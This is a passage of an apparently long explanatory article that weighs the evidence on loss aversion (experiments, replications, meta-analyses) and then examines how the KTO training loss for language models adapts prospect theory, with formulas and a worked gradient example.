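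| | $20 | Imaginary | 50% |
| | $40 | Imaginary | 35% |
| | $100 | Imaginary | 27–34% |
| Ert and Erev | 10 shekels (about $2.70) | Real | 48% |
| | 100 shekels (about $27) | Real | 22% |
| Bleichrodt and L'Haridon | €10 | Imaginary | 24% |
| | €2,000 | Imaginary | 20% |

Across the studies, most people refused an even bet once the amounts were large. The results differ sharply at around $10, where 64% of one group took the bet and 76% of another refused a very similar one. One group consisted of experienced online participants and the other of students in a laboratory. The students also made long series of choices without learning any outcomes, which Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge may have made the students more loss averse. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

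Another experiment found strong loss aversion with small amounts of real money. Zbozinek, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Decisions with Ambiguous Outcome Magnitudes Vary with Low and High Stakes*, tested 367 people online and about a year later tested 210 of them again with amounts 20 times as large. The most anyone could lose was 90 cents in the first round and $18 in the second. The average λ was 2.36 at low stakes and 2.26 at high stakes, with no significant difference (p = 0.084). Possible gains went up to $1.20 and later $24, a somewhat wider range than the losses. The experiments in the next part show that this imbalance can raise λ, though it was probably too small here to explain the whole result.

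In the two studies reported in Khan and Mukherjee's *Rethinking Loss Aversion* (2023), losses outweighed gains only at larger amounts. At smaller amounts, gains mattered at least as much as losses. Khan returned to the question in a 2025 thesis, *Role of magnitude in loss aversion under risk*.

### Changing λ by changing the list

Ert and Erev had already shown that the other bets on a list can affect how people judge a bet. They offered students a choice between an even bet for 2 shekels and a riskier one for 10. When all the other risky bets on the page were better, 34% chose the 10-shekel bet. When it was in the middle of the list, 62% did.

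Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, turned this kind of effect into a test of where loss aversion comes from. They asked 358 people online to accept or reject 64 imaginary coin tosses each. The gains ran either from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, and so did the losses, which made four combinations. For each person, Walasek and Stewart then fitted the equation

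$$
\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + gG - lL, \qquad \lambda = \frac{l}{g}
$$

P is the probability of accepting a toss with gain G and loss L, and g and l measure how strongly the person responds to each extra dollar of gain and of loss. The constant b captures a general readiness to accept or refuse bets, which should keep a preference for the status quo from inflating λ.

The table shows the median λ in this experiment, in an exact repeat with 423 new people, and in a laboratory version with 88 people who could win or lose a tenth of the stated amounts.

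| Largest gain | Largest loss | First experiment | Repeat | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | Not tested |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

When gains had twice the range of losses, people showed the usual loss aversion. When the ranges were equal, it almost disappeared, and when losses had twice the range of gains, people seemed to care slightly more about gains. The combination of ranges in the top row came from a well-known 2007 brain-imaging study, in which Tom and colleagues found a median λ of 1.93.

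Walasek and Stewart had predicted this pattern from a theory called decision by sampling. According to the theory, people have no fixed scale for the value of money. They compare an amount with others of the same kind that come to mind, and its value is the share of those comparisons that it wins. Suppose someone has recently seen these amounts:

- Gains: $8, $16, $24, $32 and $40
- Losses: $4, $8, $12, $16 and $20

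A $10 gain is larger than one of the five gains, so its value is 1/5. A $10 loss is larger than two of the five losses, so its value is 2/5. The loss therefore weighs twice as much as the gain, and only a gain of more than $16 would match it. If both lists went up to $20, a $10 gain and a $10 loss would each have a value of 2/5, and λ would be 1. Swapping the two lists would lower λ to 0.5.

λ moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not as far. With the ranges reversed, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.93, while the theory predicts 0.5. In a further experiment, Walasek and Stewart made one range three times as wide as the other and measured a λ of 2.28 where the theory predicts 3, and 1.01 where it predicts 1/3. They suggest that people who faced losses of up to $60 and gains of only up to $20 may have rejected most of the bets or changed their strategy. In later experiments with different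 ranges, loss aversion weakened less and did not reverse.

The theory could also explain loss aversion outside the laboratory. Most people make small payments more often than they receive them. A given sum therefore ranks higher among their withdrawals than among their deposits, and losing it feels more significant than gaining it. If Walasek and Stewart are right, λ depends as much on the amounts people have encountered as on the people themselves.

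### Can researchers compare λ between lists?

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that the four groups had answered different questions, so a difference in λ between groups might come from the gambles used to calculate it, even if everyone valued money the same way.

Differences in the range of stakes could make a person with no loss aversion appear to have it. This could happen, for example, if the person valued both gains and losses at the square root of the amount. The square-root curve flattens as amounts grow, so a straight line through it from $12 to $40 has a slope of about 0.10, while one from $6 to $20 has a slope of about 0.14. A researcher who fitted straight lines to the wider range of gains and the narrower range of losses would get a λ of about 1.4. With the ranges reversed, λ would be about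 0.7, even though the person's preferences were the same. With the much gentler curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the same error would raise λ only to about 1.09, so curvature of that kind could explain only a small part of the measured differences. But André and de Langhe also simulated other ways choices could depart from the fitted equation, and these too could make loss aversion seem to disappear and reverse.

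They then recalculated λ from only the gambles that all four groups had seen, and the differences between the groups disappeared. In the first experiment, this left just nine of the 64 gambles, because $12, $16 and $20 were the only amounts that appeared in both ranges.

In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) agreed that comparing λ across different sets of gambles had been a mistake. But they showed that the groups also accepted the gambles that all of them saw at very different rates. People who had seen large gains and small losses were more likely to refuse a given shared gamble than people who had seen small gains and large losses, as decision by sampling predicts. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of λ.

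The acceptance rates do not show why people refused. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 may give the loss extra weight, or may dislike any bet that could end in a loss, whatever the amounts. André and de Langhe argued in correspondence that refusals of the shared gambles rose with the stakes at the same rate in every group. This suggests that the ranges changed people's general willingness to bet but not the weight they gave to losses.

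Walasek, Mullett and Stewart doubted that this kind of task can separate the two. They randomly split a large set of risky choices from an earlier study into halves and estimated each person's λ from each half. A person with the median λ in one half could be among the least or the most loss-averse in the other. They concluded that it is "futile" to estimate λ from decisions to accept or reject bets. This undermines their own original analysis and those of many other researchers. In a further response, André and De Langhe (2021) maintained that the experiments had not shown that loss aversion can disappear. They also argued that a proper test of decision by sampling should look for results that no other theory predicts.

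### Differences between people and between settings

Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*. Participants chose between two lotteries instead of accepting or rejecting one. In three experiments, the same people made choices in two contexts, one with ranges of gains and losses that should encourage loss aversion and one with ranges that should encourage the opposite.

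The context had an inconsistent effect. In one experiment, people chose the riskier lottery 55% of the time in the context meant to encourage loss aversion and 62% of the time in the other. The context they saw first mattered more than their current one. In another experiment, people who began in the context that favored gains chose the riskier option 68% of the time there, and 66% of the time after the ranges changed. People who were more loss-averse than others in one context also tended to be so in the other. Spektor and colleagues suggest that each person has a general tendency in how they weigh gains against losses, and that context has a smaller, additional effect.

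This supports using λ to rank people more than it supports using λ to measure how much more losses count than gains. The random-halves test shows that even a ranking can fail when the choices are poorly suited to estimating λ. The size of λ is even harder to interpret, because whether people accept a bet depends partly on the other bets in the experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 is open to the same doubt because they also used lists of choices.

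The evidence for loss aversion is firmer at large stakes than at small ones, because at large stakes it does not rest on fitted values of λ alone. Most people refuse a 50–50 bet to win or lose the same amount when that amount is $40 or more, and their wealth does not easily explain this much caution. For bets of about $10 or less, results differ between studies. A fixed λ describes this pattern poorly. Even if people weighted losses at 1.5 times gains when $100 was at stake, that value would be hard to carry over to KTO, because there is no obvious way to convert an implied reward into dollars.

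## What do the large replications and meta-analyses find?

The experiments on stakes and ranges differ in too many ways for one more experiment to settle the disagreement. Larger projects can help, such as multi-site replications, which repeat the same study with many groups of people, and meta-analyses, which combine the estimates from many studies. But the best-known replications tested other parts of prospect theory and could have succeeded even if nobody were loss-averse.

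### What the replications tested

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The results replicated for 94% of the problems. Most of the theory's claims concern how choices change from one problem to another, so the researchers also compared 13 pairs of problems, and 12 of those comparisons replicated. When they looked at each country and problem separately, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

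None of these problems involves a mixed gamble, so prospect theory makes the same predictions for all 17 whether λ is 0.5, 1 or 2.25. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not answer every criticism of effects such as loss aversion. The reflection effect, in which people who are cautious about gains take risks to avoid losses, replicated least often, in 73% of the tests across countries.

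*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs, repeated 13 published findings, including the disease problem, with 36 groups and 6,344 participants. Describing the programs in terms of deaths instead of lives saved shifted people's choices by about 0.60 standard deviations, roughly half the original effect of 1.13. This is good evidence that framing matters, but it isn't evidence about λ, because the reversal does not depend on λ.

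A third project came closer to a test of loss aversion. *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits* (Dorison, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 15,929 people in 84 countries read health advice. Some read about what they could gain by following the advice, and others about what they could lose by ignoring it. The loss wording made people more anxious but had almost no effect on whether they intended to follow the advice. If losses weigh more than gains, the loss wording should persuade more people. But someone who already thinks of infection as a loss may read both messages the same way, so the experiment can't be used to estimate λ. The result does count against advising communicators to stress losses.

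### Why two meta-analyses disagree

The main evidence on the size of λ comes from Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024). In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, they pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found an average of only 1.31 in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*. Zeif and Yechiam report that the lower limit of that estimate was 1.1 and that only six of the 19 datasets behind it showed statistically significant loss aversion.

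The two teams selected studies very differently. Brown and colleagues included every empirical paper they could find that estimated λ. About half of the studies were laboratory experiments, and the others drew on sources such as field experiments, stock prices and television game shows, with one study of capuchin monkeys. The team left out papers that only compared buying and selling prices, because converting those prices into a λ would have required assumptions that the original researchers had not made. Doubts about what causes the endowment effect therefore do little to weaken the 1.955 figure.

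Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data, which left 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to every dataset, with equal curvature for gains and losses. This made the estimates easier to compare than those of Brown and colleagues, who used each λ as originally reported. But the sample was small, and it may not be typical because it depended on who still had data to share. The same three researchers also later identified a problem that fitting one model does not solve. Decisions to accept or reject bets may not be enough to separate λ from a general reluctance to gamble.

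The working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021) shows how much the average estimate depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The median of the reported estimates was 1.69, but a few very high ones, including one of 23.46, pulled the mean up to 1.97. High values also pull up the mean within studies. In 85 cases, researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants, and the means averaged 3.47 while the medians averaged 1.71.

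Averaging λ tends to overstate loss aversion because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weights losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who does the opposite (λ = 0.5). Their preferences are equal and opposite, but their mean λ is 1.25. A group with no overall tendency in either direction can therefore look loss-averse.

Brown and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme values by giving less weight to imprecise estimates. In their simplest model, each reported estimate λᵢ moves toward the overall mean λ₀ according to this formula:

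$$
\lambda_i^{\text{adjusted}} = (1-\omega_i)\,\lambda_i + \omega_i\,\lambda_0, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{se_i^2}{\tau^2 + se_i^2}
$$

Here seᵢ is the standard error of the estimate, which measures its imprecision, and τ measures how much the true values differ between studies. In the simplest model, the estimates were 1.81 for λ₀ and about 0.75 for τ. If a study reports a λ of 4, the adjusted value is about 3.9 when the standard error is 0.2, but about 2.2 when the standard error is 1.5.

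This model treats all 607 estimates as independent, although a single paper could contribute as many as 53, and assumes that the true values follow a symmetric bell curve. The team's preferred model groups estimates by paper and uses a skewed distribution, which fits the data better and raises the mean from 1.81 to 1.955. The published interval for the 1.955 estimate narrowly excludes 1.81, so it understates the uncertainty by leaving out the choice of model.

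The interval also describes only the average. In the preferred model, the values for individual papers have a standard deviation of about 0.74. Given the model's skewed distribution, about 90% of papers should have an underlying λ between 1.0 and 3.3. A researcher running a new study should expect a result somewhere in that range, even though the average is known much more precisely.

Standard errors were missing for 192 of the 607 estimates, including Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Brown and colleagues calculated 68 of the missing standard errors from other statistics and predicted the other 124 from the size of λ, as they explain in an online appendix. The results were similar when they used only estimates with standard errors available, so filling in the missing ones probably had little effect on the average.

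Brown and colleagues describe a third meta-analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), which combined 109 estimates from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. Its basic model gave a λ of 1.49, and a model that adjusted for differences between the studies gave 1.73. Both fall between the averages from the other two meta-analyses. However, shoppers may respond to a price increase for reasons other than loss aversion, such as a sense that the price is unfair.

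### Could publication bias explain the higher average?

Researchers who expect loss aversion may not write up a study that fails to find it, and journals may be less willing to publish one. Brown and colleagues found that estimates were about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, which would put λ at around 1.7. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished when they collected their data.

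The team treats 1.7 as a lower bound, because the true average should combine published and unpublished results. This is reasonable only if the unpublished papers the team found resemble the results it missed. They may not, because a researcher who found no loss aversion might never have written a paper.

A funnel plot, which sets each estimate against its precision, gives another sign of bias. Without bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Brown and colleagues found many imprecise estimates far above the average and hardly any far below it, while a large group of very precise estimates lay at the low end. They considered but rejected the explanation that the true λ might be between 0.8 and 1, with journals favoring higher estimates. Because λ cannot fall below zero, low estimates tend to have small standard errors. A 10% error, for example, is 0.1 when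 λ is 1 but 0.3 when λ is 3. Some of the asymmetry would therefore appear even if researchers published everything.

Publication bias may have raised the 1.955 average, but it can't explain why Walasek and colleagues got a lower average, since they used only published studies. The more likely cause is the choice of experiments, the reanalysis of raw data or both. Comparing the λ originally reported in those 17 articles with the reanalyzed values would help show which matters more.

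### Results change with the method

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. They estimated the curvature of the value function and the shape of probability weighting. They did not estimate the loss aversion coefficient, λ, because the earlier meta-analysis had covered it.

How researchers asked the questions was the best predictor of a study's results. People who filled in lists of choices showed less curvature than people who chose between two options at a time, and people who picked one lottery from a menu showed more. Prospect theory assumes that the method makes no difference, a principle called procedure invariance. Imai and colleagues caution that studies with different methods also differ in other ways, so the method may not be the cause. Together, all the study characteristics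 they recorded explained only about half of the variation in curvature and about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting.

This matters because researchers usually need an estimate of curvature to calculate λ. In 1992, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to risk losing $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, that answer gives a λ of 1.86. Imai and colleagues found an average curvature for gains that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, which lowers λ to 1.60 for the same answer.

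λ also depends on the unit of money when researchers allow different exponents for gains and losses, as they did for about a fifth of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' data. For example, the average exponents in Imai and colleagues are 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With those exponents and a λ of 1.955, the value function predicts that a person needs a prize of about $358 to risk $100 if the amounts are measured in dollars, but about $471 if they are measured in cents. A λ from such a study can't be interpreted without the unit and both exponents.

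Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design were strongly related to its λ, and the features they recorded together explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. The list of recorded features in their appendix includes neither the size of the stakes nor the range of gains compared with losses. The meta-analysis therefore could not test either influence, so its result does not contradict the experiments in which stakes and ranges changed λ. Both may account for some of the variation it left unexplained.

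The experiments also usually tell people the exact odds, while people outside the laboratory often learn the odds from experience. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, found no credible difference in loss aversion between the two. But few experiments on learning from experience had used mixed gambles, so a difference could still exist.

### How many people are loss-averse?

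An average λ above 1 does not show that most people are loss-averse. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured λ for each of 3,000 people in representative US surveys with real payments. About half were loss-tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains (λ below 1).

The surveys used an adaptive method, which based each question on the person's earlier answers. Some questions involved only gains or only losses, which helped to separate λ from curvature. The table gives the share of loss-tolerant people in these surveys and in similar ones with students at the University of Pittsburgh.

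| Questions | US adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey, 20 questions | 57% | 32% |
| Main survey, 10 questions | 47% | 22% |
| Earlier survey, 10 questions | 55% | 16% |

The difference is visible in the answers to one question, without any model. Participants chose between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. On average the bet loses $1, so a person who counts losses at least as heavily as gains should refuse it. In the main survey, 60% of adults took it, compared with 28% of students. In a survey aimed at economists, 87 experts predicted these results. They were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general population to accept.

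Enjoyment of gambling doesn't explain the adults' choices. Only 39% of them preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average, so they were cautious when they could only gain. Caring less about points that the researchers had just given them doesn't explain their choices either. If they saw every outcome as a gain because they would still have some points left, the same caution should have led them to refuse a bet that lost money on average. Chapman and colleagues also tested a model in which participants ignored losses beyond what the study had given them, and it fitted the choices very poorly.

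Careless answers are a more serious concern, because people who scored lower on a short test of cognitive ability were more likely to be loss-tolerant. However, the third of participants with the lowest λ accepted 87% of the bets with a negative expected value, whereas random answers would have accepted half. Of those who were loss-tolerant in the earlier survey, 71% were again about six months later. The method also started from an assumed average λ of 2.3, so any resulting bias would have made people look more loss-averse.

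Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently, and they held more of their assets in stocks. Measures of ordinary risk aversion generally had no such links to behavior. These relationships suggest that the survey captured a real difference between people, though they do not show that loss tolerance causes gambling.

Brown and colleagues had found the opposite pattern across studies, with somewhat higher λ in the general population than among students. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Chapman and colleagues point to an earlier general-population survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues, which found a median λ of 2.38. None of its 56 lotteries had a negative expected value. People with a λ of 0.5 or 0.9 would accept every fair or favorable bet, so the survey had no good way to identify strongly loss-tolerant people.

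The US result may not hold to the same extent elsewhere or at higher stakes. Chapman and colleagues cite a later survey by Delavande and colleagues, in which 43% of a representative sample were loss-tolerant. They also cite a United Kingdom survey with population estimates of λ between 1.21 and 2.41. The bets in their own study were small, and other experiments with small amounts also find weak or no loss aversion.

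Age does not explain much of the difference in loss aversion between people. Mrkva and colleagues found that older people were more loss-averse, but Zeif and Yechiam did not. Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, combined seven studies and found a small overall effect. λ seemed to fall slightly with age when they treated age as a number, but they found no effect when they sorted people into age groups.

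### The $100 bet with newer numbers

The predicted choices differ greatly depending on which average is used. The table shows how large a prize a person would need before accepting an even chance of winning it or losing $100, without probability weighting. One column uses the 1992 exponent for both gains and losses, and the other uses the stronger curvature that Imai and colleagues found for gains.

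| Source of λ | λ | Prize with exponent 0.88 | Prize with exponent 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 median | 2.25 | $251 | $335 |
| Brown and colleagues, average | 1.955 | $214 | $272 |
| Brown and colleagues, unpublished papers | 1.7 | $183 | $221 |
| Walasek and colleagues, average | 1.31 | $136 | $150 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | $100 | $100 |

Stronger curvature raises the required prize at every λ above 1. With an exponent of 0.67, even a λ of 1.955 predicts a higher prize than the original 1992 medians. Combining λ from one study with curvature from another can therefore give an inaccurate prediction. A person who gives losses less weight than gains would accept a prize below $100 with either exponent, so no row describes the loss-tolerant half of the US sample.

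### Which claims hold up

The replications and meta-analyses support some claims about loss aversion much better than others. The table combines their results with those of the experiments on inertia, stakes and ranges.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies usually report a λ above 1. | Well supported | About 94% of the estimates in the largest meta-analysis are above 1. |
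| Most people refuse an even bet when the stakes are high. | Well supported | Laboratory and online experiments agree for amounts of about $40 or more. |
| People differ in how they weigh gains against losses. | Well supported | The differences partly persist over months and between sets of bets. |
| Most people are loss-averse when about $10 is at stake. | Conditional | Most students are, but only about half of US adults are, and the result depends on the bets offered. |
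| The average λ is about 2. | Conditional | This holds for published estimates taken as reported, but reanalyzed data give about 1.3. |
| Loss aversion causes the endowment effect. | Conditional | Mrkva and colleagues found a clear correlation, but other large studies found little or none. |
| Nearly everyone is loss-averse. | Unsupported | Even in student samples, between a sixth and a third of people are loss-tolerant. |
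| One value of λ applies to all people, stakes and kinds of outcome. | Unsupported | λ varies widely between people and studies, and most of the variation remains unexplained. |

The claim that λ averages about 2 is the hardest to grade. Brown and colleagues have far more data, but it is less comparable than Walasek and colleagues' data. Neither group corrects for experiments that offered larger gains than losses. That imbalance tends to raise λ, so the true average for money is more likely below 2 than above it.

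There is much less evidence about loss aversion for outcomes other than money. Of the studies that Brown and colleagues pooled, 83% used money as the reward. The rest used a variety of rewards, with only a few studies each on consumer goods, food or health. KTO applies loss aversion to good and bad answers from a language model, and a person's λ for those may differ from their λ for winning and losing dollars.

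## How does KTO turn prospect theory into a training loss?

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they leave the search for a better one to future work. KTO still starts from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, but the derivation replaces or removes each part.

| Prospect theory | KTO | Reason the paper gives |
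|---|---|---|
| An amount of money | The implied reward, in nats | It fits the way language models learn to predict text. |
| A power curve with exponent α | The logistic function, with steepness β | The exponent makes training numerically unstable. |
| A reference point, usually what a person has now | A divergence estimated from mismatched prompts and outputs | People compare an output with other possible outputs, but sampling those is slow. |
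| Probability weighting | Nothing | People do not see a language model's full probability distribution. |
| One λ for everything below the reference point | λ_D for examples marked desirable and λ_U for examples marked undesirable | The weights should correspond to λ once training has converged. |

### Implied reward in place of money

KTO replaces the sum of money in a gamble with the implied reward, r_θ(x, y), which is the natural log of an output's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The reward is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A reward of 1 nat means training has made the output about 2.7 times as probable, and a reward of 5 nats means about 148 times.

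Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this choice in two ways. First, the implied reward is the drop in an output's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), and language models also learn to reduce surprisal when they train on ordinary text. Second, they use the result behind DPO that, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, β times the implied reward equals the true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. If training went perfectly, better answers to a given prompt would therefore have higher implied rewards.

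Before that point, the implied reward is a poor indicator of quality. At the start of training, it is zero for every output, good or bad. A reader cannot see that an answer has become 148 times as probable, and would gain nothing from knowing it. In prospect theory, the amount itself shows whether an outcome is good or bad, since winning $100 is better than losing $100. KTO gets that information from the label, and the implied reward measures how far training has moved the output's probability. This difference affects how λ can be interpreted.

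### A symmetric curve

KTO replaces the power curve with the logistic function σ. The paper attributes numerical instability to the exponent without going into detail. One source of trouble is the slope of x^0.88, which is 0.88/x^0.12 and grows without limit as x approaches zero. At the start of training, every implied reward is exactly zero. The logistic function avoids this problem because its slope never exceeds 1/4.

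The two curves have a similar shape near the reference point. Both flatten as gains or losses grow, so the logistic function keeps diminishing sensitivity. Farther out, the logistic function levels off, while the 1992 curve keeps rising, and doubling any gain multiplies its value by about 1.84. With β = 0.1, moving an output from 50 to 100 nats above the reference point raises its logistic value by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

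The more important change is that the logistic function is symmetric:

$$
\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)
$$

The logistic function's value at the reference point is 0.5. Moving 3 nats above that point raises the value by exactly as much as moving 3 nats below lowers it, so the curve has a λ of 1. Replacing prospect theory's value function with this curve therefore removes loss aversion, and KTO can only have any if it is added back another way.

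The new setting β takes the role of α. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a larger β as making the imagined person more cautious about gains and more willing to take risks over losses, because the curve flattens sooner on both sides. They add that in practice β has much the same effect as in DPO, where it controls how far the model drifts from the reference model. A developer can choose β for that purpose without any view about people's attitudes to risk.

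### A reference point from mismatched answers

KTO's reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of the outputs that the model in training would itself produce. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$
z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x, y')\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
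$$

It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

The paper's description of the comparison changed between versions. At first, people were supposed to judge an output against all possible pairs of prompts and outputs. In a later version they judge it against other outputs for the same prompt. The later description has a neat consequence. Write r(x, y) for the true reward that RLHF tries to maximize. At the optimum, both the implied reward and the reference point contain the same prompt-specific term, so it cancels:

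$$
\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y')]
$$

The right-hand side measures how much better this output is than the model's average answer to the same prompt, which is a sensible definition of "gain".

The cancellation does not survive in practice, because KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch of examples. Sampling new outputs from the model is slow, so the method takes m examples that are already in the batch, pairs each prompt with an output that belongs to a different prompt, and averages the log ratios. It replaces a negative average with zero:

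$$
\hat z_0 = \max(0,\, \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_\theta(x_k, y'_k)
$$

The method pairs each prompt x_k with y′_k, an output taken from a different prompt. If a batch of four gives log ratios of 3, 1, −1 and 5, the reference point is their average, 2. If the average were −0.5, the reference point would be 0.

This is a biased estimate of the divergence, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the bias is desirable. People overweight whatever comes to mind easily (the availability heuristic, another idea from Tversky and Kahneman), so a rater's sense of what is normal should lean toward outputs they have judged recently. That may be true of raters, but it is a weak defense of this estimate, because a rater sees each answer with its own prompt and a batch can mix examples from many raters. The estimate saves computation, which is a good enough reason to use it.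 *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, instead describes z₀ as an average over the whole dataset, which a moving average approximates during training.

KTO also treats z₀ as a fixed number when it calculates an update, so it does not directly train the model to lower z₀. The paper's intuition is that a model cannot improve by crudely raising the implied reward of a good output, because the reference point would rise too, so it must learn what makes that output good. This pressure is indirect, because a higher reference point only changes where each example sits on the curve, and therefore how strongly it affects the next update.

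### Probability weighting and the paper's gamble

In prospect theory, the utility of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by a decision weight that reflects its perceived probability. KTO drops these weights because users see individual outputs, not the odds of getting them. This is reasonable, but the same argument counts against using implied reward as the outcome, because people cannot see the two probabilities used to calculate it either.

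KTO also takes its average over a fixed dataset, whose outputs may come from other models or from people, and weights each output by how often it appears there. Measuring the utility of the model's own generations would require averaging over the outputs that the model produces. The paper's description of KTO as a method that "directly maximizes the utility of generations" is therefore loose, even if the value function is right.

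The paper's example of loss aversion, in which a person takes a sure $60 over a gamble, shows how much probability weighting can matter. In the 2024 conference version, the gamble pays $100 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, so the stated expected value of $80 is correct, though it is wrong for the gamble in the current version. A person who takes the $60 gives up $20 on average. Neither version contains a loss, so λ cannot explain the choice.

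The 1992 medians show what does explain it. With the curve alone, the 2024 gamble is worth

$$
100 \times 0.8^{1/0.88} \approx 78
$$

dollars, only $2 below its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted probability weighting gives the 80% chance a weight of about 0.61, and this lowers the figure to about $57. In prospect theory, nearly all of the caution in the paper's example of loss aversion comes from the one component that KTO leaves out.

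### The full formula

The remaining substitution replaces λ with two weights. KTO gives each example this value:

$$
v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(z) & \text{for a desirable output} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-z) & \text{for an undesirable output} \end{cases} \qquad z = \beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)
$$

The training loss is then

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]
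$$

where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the training loss from going below zero. For a good output, the value rises as the implied reward rises. For a bad output, the sign of z is reversed, so the value rises as the implied reward falls.

An equivalent form makes the role of the weights easier to see. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another method for training on preferences, writes KTO's training loss for a single example as

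$$
\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad z = \beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)
$$

Each weight multiplies the loss on every example with one label. The first draft of the KTO paper kept the weights outside the value function, in a separate weighting term. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in a footnote that they moved the weights inside to make the formula easier to compare with the one in prospect theory. The move didn't change the training loss, so the weights' resemblance to λ in prospect theory is partly due to notation.

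### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the training loss shows how strongly each example pushes on the model. The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and z changes by β for each nat of implied reward. The reference model is frozen and KTO holds z₀ fixed, so the only part left to differentiate is the log probability under the model in training:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[s_y\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]
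$$

Here s_y is −1 for a desirable output and +1 for an undesirable one. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes desirable outputs more probable and undesirable ones less probable. The gradient factor is the absolute value of the number in front of the last term.

Suppose β = 0.1, the implied reward is 5 and the reference point is 2. Then z = 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.574. With both weights at 1, the gradient factor is

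$$
0.1 \times 0.574 \times 0.426 \approx 0.0244
$$

KTO uses the same factor to raise the probability of a good output as to lower the probability of a bad one. The resulting changes to the model can still differ in size, because the gradient of the log probability depends on the output's text.

λ_U is now 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's median, and λ_D is still 1. The table also includes outputs with an implied reward of −1, which is as far below the reference point as 5 is above it.

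| Label | Implied reward | Position | Factor with equal weights | Factor with λ_U = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | Above | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| Good | −1 | Below | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| Bad | 5 | Above | 0.0244 | 0.0550 |
| Bad | −1 | Below | 0.0244 | 0.0550 |

The weight multiplies the factor for every bad example by 2.25, wherever the example lies on the curve, which has the same effect as counting each bad example 2.25 times in the training loss. In prospect theory, λ depends on position. A good output at −1 would get a larger factor than a good output at 5, because only the first lies below the reference point. In KTO the two factors are the same at any setting of the weights, so the curve for a single example is no steeper on the loss side.

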